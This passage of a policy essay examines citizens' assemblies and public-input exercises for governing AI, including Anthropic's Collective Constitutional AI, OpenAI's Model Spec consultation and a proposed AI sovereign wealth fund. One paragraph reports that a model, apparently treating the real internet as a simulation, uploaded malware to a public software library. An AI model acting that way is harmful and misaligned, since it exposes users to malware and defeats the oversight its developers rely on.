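A pure lottery would often get this balance wrong. If a group makes up 10% of the population and the organisers draw 100 people, the chance that exactly *k* of them belong to the group is C(100, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the 100 people. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 4 gives about 2.4%, so the group would get fewer than five seats in roughly one draw in 42. If the population consists of ten such groups, at least one will get fewer than five seats in about one draw in five.

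The group is much more likely to be underrepresented when people can decline invitations. If its members accept half as often as everyone else, they make up only 5.3% of the volunteers, and the group gets fewer than five seats 39% of the time. A quota of ten seats for the group prevents this.

### Briefing, discussion and voting

The members then hear from experts who disagree. For the hospital question, they might hear from a hospital's head of security, an AI company, a researcher who thinks everyone should have access to such tools and a police officer who investigates attacks. They also need numbers. If 20,000 untrained people a year tried to use the model for a break-in, there would be 200 break-ins if one attempt in 100 worked, and 20 if one in 1,000 did.

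After each presentation, the members question the experts and then discuss the answers and the presentation at small tables. A facilitator at each table makes sure everyone speaks and nobody dominates. Members can also ask for other experts, as they did in the French climate convention of 2019–20.

For the final vote, the organisers could borrow the layout that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly used for abortion in 2017. Its draft ballot listed possible reasons for an abortion down the side and time limits across the top, with a box for members who preferred not to give an opinion. An AI ballot could list types of user and limits on risk. Suppose 100 members vote like this:

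| Who may use the model | Nobody, at any risk | If under 1 in 1,000 attempts would work | If under 1 in 100 would work | No limit | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general public | 18 | 41 | 27 | 9 | 5 |
| Security staff whose identity and employer the company has checked | 6 | 10 | 22 | 57 | 5 |

No option for the general public has a majority, but the options run from strictest to most lenient, so the assembly can adopt the middle member's choice. Of the 95 members with an opinion, the 48th from the strict end chose the limit of 1 in 1,000. That limit is also easy to defend, since 59 members wanted it or a stricter one and 77 would allow release under it or a more lenient one.

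The assembly's answer might then read:

> A company may offer the public an AI model only if an untrained person using it to try to break into a hospital, power or water system would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. Security staff whose identity and employer the company has checked may use more capable models. The company must prove that a model meets the limit, and may not release it if the evidence is unclear.

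### From an answer to a technical standard

A company could not yet test a model against this text because several of its phrases are open to interpretation. The regulator's technical staff would have to define them.

| The assembly's words | What the standard could require |
|---|---|
| "a person without training" | Adults who have never worked in computer security or studied it |
| "tried to use it" | Up to 40 hours with the model, including attempts to get round its safeguards |
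| "a hospital, power or water system" | Replica networks that the regulator builds and changes every year |
| "less than once in 1,000 attempts" | No success in 2,995 attempts |
| "offer the public" | Free or paid access, and publishing the model's weights |

The figure of 2,995 comes from a standard statistical calculation. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts would be 0.999^*n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 2,995. For a limit of 1 in 100, about a tenth as many attempts (299) would be enough. At $1,000 an attempt, testing to the stricter limit would cost about $3 million, compared with roughly $700 million of computing for Grok 4's training run.

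Time would be a bigger problem. Even with 500 testers at once, the trial would take six weeks, and companies change their models every few weeks. The staff could let companies test routine updates with cheap automated attacks and require the full trial only when a model does much better on those than its predecessor. The assembly's text doesn't mention this shortcut, so the members should have a chance to object to it.

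In the French climate convention, lawyers turned the members' proposals into legal language, and members could reject a text with at least 15 votes against it. Sixty-eight members took part in the vote and rejected 5 of 95 texts. Members of the housing group had also complained that experts had added penalties the group had never discussed, and they got the experts to correct the document.

The members can't make their answer law on their own. A legislature could promise in advance to hold a yes-or-no vote on the text by a fixed date. It could instead pass a law requiring the regulator to adopt the answer unless it publishes evidence that some part is unworkable. That law would put the assembly at about L3 on the scale by Ovadya and colleagues. Either way, the government should publish a formal response explaining anything it rejects. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* also recommends a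 public progress report after three months and every six months from then on.

### What happened in Ireland and France

Organisers have already tried citizens' assemblies on AI. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes one in the United States. Assemblies on other subjects have a longer record, and the best-known success is Ireland's assembly on abortion, which the country's constitution then almost entirely prohibited. Ninety-nine citizens and a former Supreme Court judge met over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017 and heard from 17 organisations, including the Catholic bishops and Doctors for Choice.

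The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the constitutional ban on abortion as it stood. The Citizens' Assembly reported that 64% thought the law should allow abortion without a specific reason. Of that 64%, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks, 44% a limit of 22 weeks and 8% no limit. Counting all voting members from the strictest option, as in the AI example, the middle member chose 12 weeks.

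In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the ban on abortion, although many politicians thought the assembly had gone further than the country would accept. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Voters might have supported the change without the assembly, because Irish opinion had been shifting for years, but the assembly did give politicians a specific proposal on a subject many of them had avoided. But in March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that had grown out of a later assembly on gender equality, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting against. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

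The French climate convention is a closer model for AI because its 150 members had to write detailed measures for whole industries. The government asked them to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. In June 2020, after seven weekends, they adopted 149 recommendations in a 500-page report. The closest vote was on a lower motorway speed limit, which 60% supported, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*.

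The members did not simply follow the experts. They refused to endorse a national carbon tax, although most of the experts who spoke to them favoured one. President Emmanuel Macron, who had called the convention after mass protests against such a tax, may have hoped that they would endorse it. When the head of the Paris airports lectured them on the history of the climate, a member interrupted to ask what it would take to reduce short flights.

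*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that by 2025 the French government had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in a modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed recommendations. An assembly on AI can therefore improve its chances by writing detailed recommendations, but most of the rules it would want to impose on AI companies are prohibitions and duties, which the French government was least willing to adopt.

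The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response, according to the consultancy Carbone 4. Politicians have since reversed some of the measures. Mehr Demokratie reports that Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired the convention, pointed in 2025 to the rollback of low-emission zones and uncertainty about support for home renovation.

### What reviews of many assemblies have found

The strongest evidence is about the people who take part. In *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, the campaigning organisation People Powered reviewed 66 studies from 24 countries and concluded that assemblies reliably increase members' knowledge, skills and confidence that they can influence politics. It also found consistent evidence that people who only hear about an assembly come to trust the government more. People Powered promotes assemblies, so it might be inclined to read the evidence generously, but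 it warns that these benefits "aren't automatic".

Researchers are less confident about the effects on policy. CAST, a British research centre, says in its briefing *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) that the effects of national climate assemblies "are still not fully understood". According to the title of a paper in Pfeffer's dissertation (2026), assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate policy, "but it's been rare". Gdańsk, which held Poland's first assemblies, appeared to have followed their recommendations closely, but *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies* found on closer inspection that this was less clear. A city may, for instance, accept a recommendation to do something it had already planned.

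It is also unclear how much assemblies persuade the wider public. In a June 2020 poll, 74% of French people approved of the climate convention's main proposals. But researchers who observed the convention concluded that it had failed to win significant public support, according to The Living Library's *Co-construction in deliberative democracy*.

### Three claims by One Project

The recommendations of France's convention were not binding, although One Project writes that it "produced binding climate recommendations". Macron promised to send them "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. But the prime minister told the members at their first meeting that the constitution gave the government and parliament a say that nobody could bypass. Macron rejected three of the recommendations himself, and the Senate blocked a referendum on adding climate protection to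 the constitution. The French think tank IDDRI noted that the convention left the government and parliament a lot of room to respond.

One Project also claims that "Brazil's participatory budgeting", in which residents help decide how a city spends part of its money, "reduced infant mortality by 20%". The figure probably comes from *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets* (Wampler and Touchton, 2014), which reported a drop of almost 20%, but only in cities that had used the method for more than eight years. The underlying study, *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014), covered Brazil's 253 largest cities and found that infant mortality was about 11% lower with participatory budgeting. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) estimated a fall of only 5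 to 10% of the 1990 rate.

Touchton and Wampler compared cities of similar size, wealth, politics and region, but the cities did not adopt participatory budgeting at random, so those that kept it for eight years may have been better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that participatory budgeting isn't a citizens' assembly. Any resident could attend the Brazilian meetings, there was no lottery, and mayors did not have to carry out the projects in the budget. The research is decent evidence that a city spends money better when poor residents help to direct it, but it provides very little evidence about whether 100 people chosen by lottery would write good rules for AI.

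One Project's third claim is that an assembly "can produce policy in weeks". But the Irish assembly spent five months on abortion, and the French convention spent nine on climate. France's new assembly on public finances should take three to four months and cost about €3 million. At its recent pace of growth, the computing power used to train frontier models would more than triple in nine months. An assembly should therefore set limits on harm, such as the 1 in 1,000 limit, that would still make sense for a model developed after the members first met.

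### Who frames the question, and who accepts the invitation?

Whoever writes the question and picks the experts can shape the answer. At France's climate convention, a committee of 15 made decisions such as whether participants could discuss nuclear power. Seven of the committee's members came from the council that hosted the convention, and Macron had put that council's future in doubt. The final report was supposed to be about emissions, but it also recommended giving the council a larger role. An AI assembly would be vulnerable to similar influence if an AI company or a ministry with a stake in the industry ran it.

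Organisers can reduce this risk by giving critics and supporters of the AI industry equal places on the committee and letting members change the question. Members of Ireland's citizens' assembly revised their ballot before they voted on whether to allow abortion without a specific reason. Even so, a senator later asked why they had never been given the option to vote for a positive right to abortion.

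Quotas also can't fix every difference between people who accept an invitation and people who don't. Suppose half the public is very worried about AI and accepts 4% of the time, while the other half accepts 2% of the time. Two thirds of the volunteers will be very worried, and balancing them by age and region may barely change this. The organisers could ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and set quotas for those attitudes too. Britain's climate assembly did this with concern about climate change, and its members included people who were not at all concerned, as FDSD (2020) points out.

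People who work weekends or care for children are also likely to decline an invitation to join, so it helps to pay members and provide childcare. France paid its members about as much as jurors, while Ireland covered only their expenses. Of Ireland's original 99 members, 17 left before the first working meeting and another 11 left before the final abortion vote. Organisers later removed seven replacements after learning that an employee of the polling company had recruited them through acquaintances.

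### Power without elections

Voters can't remove an assembly member who makes a bad decision. Supporters see this as an advantage, because members have no donors and no next election to worry about. Voters can't remove jurors either, and a jury's verdict can send someone to prison. But a jury applies a law that elected legislators wrote, whereas a binding assembly would write the rule itself.

People could still try to influence the members, even without donors. Few assemblies have had enough power to be worth corrupting, so their clean record is weak evidence of how one with binding power would fare. Two networks of political groups spent $117 million on the 2026 midterms to influence who would regulate AI, and trying to influence 51 people would cost much less. An AI assembly would need rules that juries already have, such as keeping members' names secret until the vote and making it a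 crime to offer them anything.

Another criticism is that an assembly dissolves once it has reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to sortition and deliberation, and too little to the lasting groups of citizens that shape politics over time. Parties, unions and campaigns still exist when a company breaks a rule five years later. An assembly that reviewed its own rule every two years, with new members each time, would partly meet this objection.

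The best way to make an assembly accountable is to let voters or their representatives have the last word, as in Ireland. An assembly could draft the rule on hospital attacks, and the legislature could accept or reject it without amendments. Legislators would have to vote in public, so voters would know whom to blame. This gives the assembly less power than Rosenstein wants, but a company that lost would find it harder to argue that 100 strangers had no right to regulate it.

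### When the government ignores the answer

Graham Smith, who chairs a network that studies climate assemblies, thinks recommendations "too often" have no effect because organisers put all their effort into the event itself. He explains in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land* that the question doesn't always match a decision the authority is about to make. An assembly on hospital attacks would be far more useful six months before a legislature votes on an AI bill than six months after.

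A government can also call an assembly to postpone a difficult decision. In October 2016, Irish ministers opposed a bill to repeal the abortion ban, arguing that it would pre-empt the assembly's discussion. The delay ended because parliament had set up a committee in advance to deal with the report within six months. Smith finds that assemblies have the most influence where the authority has prepared to receive the recommendations, often by continuing to support the members afterwards. For the rule on hospital attacks, this would mean that before the members first meet, the authority hires the technical staff who will write the standard, and later pays a few members to check the staff's work.

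## What has happened when companies and governments asked the public about AI?

Companies and governments have asked the public about AI many times since 2023, but they have rarely prepared to act on the answers in the way Smith recommends. Some of these exercises changed a company's rules slightly, and one came shortly before a new law. In every case, a company or a government kept the final decision.

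### How 1,000 Americans wrote principles for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution, or set of principles, for its model Claude. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the idea is appealing because, if written principles steer a model, the public can write them. The experiment is probably still the most complete attempt to turn people's votes into a trained model.

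A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in pilots without this requirement had submitted confused, off-topic statements. The requirement made the exercise easier to run but excluded the people who knew least about AI, even though AI affects them too.

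Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything it thought training could not achieve, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose the larger group has 70% of the participants. If 99% of that group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 84% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If 86% of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so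 only the second statement would get into the constitution.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) chose the agreement cut-off because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than by asking how much agreement a rule needs. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

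To train a model on such principles, developers have it write two answers to the same request, and a second model picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers then use thousands of these choices to train the first model to give the preferred kind of answer. The researchers trained one small model on the public's principles and a control model on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps, so any difference between the models should come from the principles.

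The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the control) and on school maths (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, most clearly on disability and physical appearance. People who compared the models' answers for harmlessness slightly preferred the control, equivalent to choosing it in about 53% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists know it was real, and the control refused to answer.

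The public's model also gave answers to political survey questions that were slightly less like those of real Americans, whether conservative or liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's principles stressed impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. A company therefore can't measure public control by checking whether its chatbot's answers match the average voter's, because a model can follow the public's wishes and still answer differently.

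The models' behaviour depended on the engineers' choices as well as the principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes early versions that apologised for their harmful answers when a user had only typed "hey". The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. They also used the same training requests for both models, which they called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had few relevant requests.

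About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The rest put more emphasis on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities, but Anthropic would have objected to few of them. The scoring method made this likely, because it removed every statement on which the two groups disagreed. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, and neither statement was included. The method is good at finding rules that nearly everyone already accepts, but citizens would still need something like an assembly to settle the questions that divide them.

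### What is left of the experiment in Claude

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one of the public's principles from the experiment, which tells the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the change reduced stereotyping. Most of Claude 3's other principles were ones Anthropic had published in 2023.

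In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that list with a new constitution of about 80 pages. Anthropic credits its staff, several Claude models and 17 named outsiders, including a Catholic bishop and two of the Forethought researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups. It doesn't credit the 2023 participants. The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the company proved public participation could work and then ignored the evidence.

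Abiri's criticism is slightly too strong. It overlooks the Claude 3 principle, and three of the Anthropic researchers who worked on the experiment gave feedback on the 2026 constitution, so they may have applied some of the experiment's lessons. But readers can't trace any line of that constitution to a public vote, so if the participants still influence Claude, nobody outside the company can tell how.

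Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the 17 outsiders, said Anthropic admits that its document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

Anthropic now asks far more people for their views. It has surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, according to Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions*. It has also invited the public to send in hard questions and promised to report what it does about them, which could make the public's influence easier to trace. But people who answer a survey have less power than the 1,000 Americans who wrote principles in 2023.

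Writing the constitution would also give citizens only partial control over Claude. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that Claude does not always follow its constitution. In one case, the model Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library, where it was available to users for about an hour. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Citizens would therefore need some say over which models a constitution covers and how to check that those models follow it.

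### What OpenAI and Meta did with the answers

In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 that applied and gave each $100,000 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams tested methods such as online discussions with AI moderators. In January 2024, OpenAI said it would set up its own team to build on their work, but it had not promised to adopt any rule the projects produced.

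OpenAI later asked the public about the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choice. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for places where the people and the model disagreed.

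The ranking model and people agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree about half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also notes that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

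Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which ones to accept. The reviewers adopted some and rejected or postponed others, including more freedom to write political messages for particular groups of voters and erotica for adults. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing the change on political messages. The participants judged one answer at a time, so they had no reason to think about what would happen if somebody sent a million such messages. AI can out-persuade expert humans, and following the rankings could have made mass manipulation easier. OpenAI would have done better to explain this risk to the participants and ask them again. If they had still wanted the change, OpenAI would have had to give them a more convincing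 reason for refusing.

The 2025 exercise is the public input most likely to still shape a released model, because OpenAI said it would include the accepted changes in the next version of the Model Spec, which guides its models. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. But it revises the document often and can later remove the changes it accepted.

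Meta worked with Stanford University on what it calls community forums. In October 2023, one forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed chatbots in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same poll before and after. Most thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a human as long as users knew it was a chatbot. Meta treated the results as advice.

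A news report later had a much clearer effect on Meta's chatbots than the forum did. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that internal Meta rules, approved by the company's staff, had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The journalists could force this change because they had seen the rules, which the forum's participants had not.

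### What governments did with the answers

Governments most often consult the public by publishing a document and inviting comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI. The United States received 326 comments on whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models, Australia received 510 on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI plan.

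Colombia gave people only nine days to comment on its draft AI plan and did not attach the draft to its announcement. More than half of the commenters were academics. The ministry published the final plan six days after comments closed and said that citizens had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found its structure and content unchanged. In the United States, many anonymous commenters defended open models, and the government's report in July 2024 recommended against restricting them for the time being. The report did not show whether the comments had made any difference.

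Australia tried harder than the other two governments. It gave people two months to comment, held roundtables and an online town hall, and published a response that linked the public's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of experts to help design safety rules. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, although the government did answer a request for oversight by consulting more experts, and the group stopped work in September 2024.

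They also criticise all three governments for hearing from far less than 1% of the population. But a good sample of 1,000 people can represent a country better than 500,000 comments from people with strong opinions. The bigger problem with open consultations is that people choose whether to take part, and companies have more staff to write submissions than anyone else.

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted about 200,000 random phone numbers. About 450 of the people who responded then met online to discuss scam adverts, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Four months later, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to check who was paying for adverts and to remove scams. The public was already angry about these adverts, so the law might have passed anyway. But the ministry had asked a narrow question when legislators were ready to act, and it got a result much faster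 than any of the other governments in this section.

The École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up two weekends, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them. University graduates made up a larger share of the volunteers than of the people who replied, but the lottery largely corrected this.

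*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the assembly's 40 members adopted 20 proposals after four days. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses. The tax would be hard to apply because it would require proof of which jobs a particular product had destroyed. The members had no time to work out such details, and no public body had promised to reply to them.

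The members also proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. An EPFL professor had given the main introduction to AI, which covered Swiss AI projects. This doesn't mean that the organisers steered the result, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But France's climate convention also recommended a larger role for its host. A university that does AI research has an obvious interest in the outcome, so an organiser with nothing to gain from the proposals would be better.

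The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public for one day in spring 2026. The organisers did not choose them by lottery, so the group can't represent the public in the way a citizens' assembly can. It recommended that the UK set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, according to University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. It also called for a trust to share the benefits of any new commercial data centre in Scotland with the local community, and a legal test of public benefit before companies could use Scottish health data.

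The European Commission ran the largest of the lottery-based panels. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and delivered 23 recommendations in November 2026. AI was one of many subjects, including media literacy, social cohesion and crisis preparedness. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission says the recommendations will inform its work on "democratic resilience". But it had already proposed the KIDS Act in September, before the panel finished, so the members could not influence the draft of one of its most important laws on AI products.

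### How much power each exercise transferred

On the Democracy Levels scale, the organiser decides alone at L0. Citizens inform the decision at L1 and write the default rule at L2. The Swiss and Scottish events don't fit the scale well because their organisers, mainly universities, had no power over AI policy that they could share.

| Exercise | Who took part | Level | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
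| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans from a survey panel | Close to L2 for the test model, L1 for Claude | One principle in Claude 3 |
| Taiwan on scam adverts, 2024 | About 450 people, invited at random | L1 | A law four months later |
| OpenAI on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | L1 | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Australia's consultation, 2023 | 510 submissions from anyone interested | L1 | A temporary group of experts |
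| European panel, 2026 | About 150 people chosen by lottery | L1 | Nothing yet |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | L1 | No promised change |
| US and Colombian consultations, 2024 | 326 and 73 comments from anyone interested | L1 | No documented change |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | People in ten teams' trials | L0 | A new team at OpenAI |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people chosen by lottery | No power to transfer | No official response promised |
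| Edinburgh Exchange, 2026 | 99 people, mostly from interested organisations | No power to transfer | No official response promised |

The number of participants had little to do with how much changed. A law followed Taiwan's consultation of 450 people, while Anthropic's surveys of more than 130,000 people have so far led only to a promise to report back. It seems to matter more whether the organiser has a decision to make and can carry it out quickly.

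### Do these exercises lend legitimacy without giving up control?

Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, asks whether public consultations run by AI companies are real oversight or "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she points out that the companies choose the questions, can ignore the answers and sometimes exclude people who know little about AI. Abiri adds that publishing rules doesn't make a company accountable to the people those rules affect.

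OpenAI partly concedes the point by saying that a key goal of its 2025 exercise was "increasing legitimacy behind how we shape how models behave". It is reasonable for a company to want legitimacy if it gives up some control to get it, but OpenAI's participants didn't choose the requests they reviewed, see the final proposals or have any way to appeal. They also had no say over whether the company should build more powerful models or show adverts. None of the company exercises asked the public about decisions that could cost the company a lot of money.

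These exercises have done little to make people trust the companies. In the Swiss survey, only 10% trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and 42% for the Swiss authorities. Legislators might still see less need for a law if a company can say that it has already consulted the public.

Supporters answer that nobody knew how to turn public opinion into a model's behaviour until somebody tried. Collective Constitutional AI showed that it could be done without making the model less capable, and the researchers published their data, code and a long list of their own questionable choices. Companies that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to publish that list. Chwalisz also calls the company exercises important building blocks, and Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, calls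 Anthropic's experiment promising but "still nascent".

This was a good defence in 2023, but it gets weaker each year that companies don't use the methods for a real decision. Anthropic had a working method when it wrote its 2026 constitution, but relied on staff and invited experts. A long document full of moral reasoning is harder to write by vote than a list of short principles, but Anthropic could have asked a citizens' panel to decide a few of the hardest questions in the document or to approve the finished text.

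Weinberg argues that citizens should be able to trace what happened to their contributions, which is a practical way to judge future exercises. A company could publish every proposal with its decision and reasons, and let an independent auditor check the list. OpenAI's 2025 report came fairly close to this. The public would still only have input, but a company that had to explain each refusal publicly would find it harder to claim support it didn't have.

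A government could go further without waiting for companies to volunteer. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans chosen by lottery, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions from a pool written by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

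The council would choose between three finished constitutions, so its members wouldn't need to draft one. Companies could still sell other models to customers outside government, and a company that disliked all three constitutions could give up its government business. The main weakness is that experts from government and industry would write the training material, and a federal agency would vet the candidate constitutions for serious risks. They could favour the constitutions that suited them before the council voted. Critics of the industry should therefore help write the material, and the agency should have to publish its reasons for excluding a candidate.

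## Should the public own AI companies or build its own AI?

A citizens' council could choose the principles a chatbot follows, but shareholders would still own the company, elect its directors and keep its profits. Public ownership would make citizens shareholders too. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to hold half of every large AI company and vote its shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that the companies hand over 5%. Others would rather spend public money on building public AI, which doesn't require owning any part of OpenAI or Google.

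### How the Sanders fund would work

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, is based on the claim that AI gets its value from everyone's work. It would tax companies half their stock if they take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and equipment, models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or advanced robotics. The tax would reach companies much smaller than OpenAI, which takes in $200 million about every three days. That estimate uses OpenAI's revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. A robot maker whose annual sales grew from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock.

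Companies would pay in new shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each. It can't hand over 50 of them, so it creates another 100 and gives those to the fund, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The business is worth no more than before, so each of the 200 shares is now worth about $5. An investor with 10 shares now owns 5% of the company instead of 10%, and those shares are worth about $50 instead of $100.

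The fund would get half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. If the tax applied to SpaceX as a whole, Elon Musk's 82.4% of the votes would fall to 41.2%. The fund would have exactly half the votes, so it could block any proposal that needed a majority. It could usually pass one too, because some other shareholders wouldn't vote.

Each time a company later issued shares, even as pay for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make it expensive to raise money from investors. Suppose the company is worth $2,000, of which the fund and the private owners each hold $1,000. It sells new shares for $100 and buys chips that add exactly $100 to its value. The company is then worth $2,100, and the fund's half is worth $1,050, although the fund paid nothing. The other half is also worth $1,050, but the new investors need $100 of that to match what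 they paid, which leaves the original owners with $950. The original owners would break even only if the chips added $200.

Companies would probably borrow more, because the fund gets no shares when a company takes out a loan. But the amounts are very large. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November 2026. People who want AI to develop more slowly may see the extra cost as an advantage, but it would also apply to money raised for safety research.

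The bill would require companies that also have other businesses to split off their AI business within 90 days. An AI company couldn't share directors with a non-AI company, lend to one or belong to one. SpaceX would have to separate its chatbot business from its rocket business, and Google would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, which already relies on them. Read literally, the bill would also force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic, which Zinner puts at 14.6% and 13.4%. AT&T had two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s, so 90 days is probably far too short.

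Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and put the fund's representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors normally have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, but the fund's representatives could put these goals first even when that cost money, and nobody could sue them for it. For example, they could vote to spend three more months testing a model while a competitor released its own. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, so the public would learn more about these decisions than it does now.

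### Where would the payments come from?

The AI sovereign wealth fund proposed by Bernie Sanders would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans. OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so most of the $7 trillion must come from bigger companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

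Sanders says the money would come from company dividends, and he admits that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is almost as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Large American companies typically pay dividends of a little over 1% of their value a year. At that rate the fund would receive about $80 billion, or roughly $230 a person.

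The companies that Sanders most wants to control would contribute little of this. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it took in during the first quarter of 2026, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic is also unprofitable and has $6.2 billion of debt, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026).

The fund could raise cash by selling shares. The bill only prevents the annual payments from requiring a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund wouldn't be allowed to sell shares. If the commission sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% over ten years, and the public's share of the votes would fall with it.

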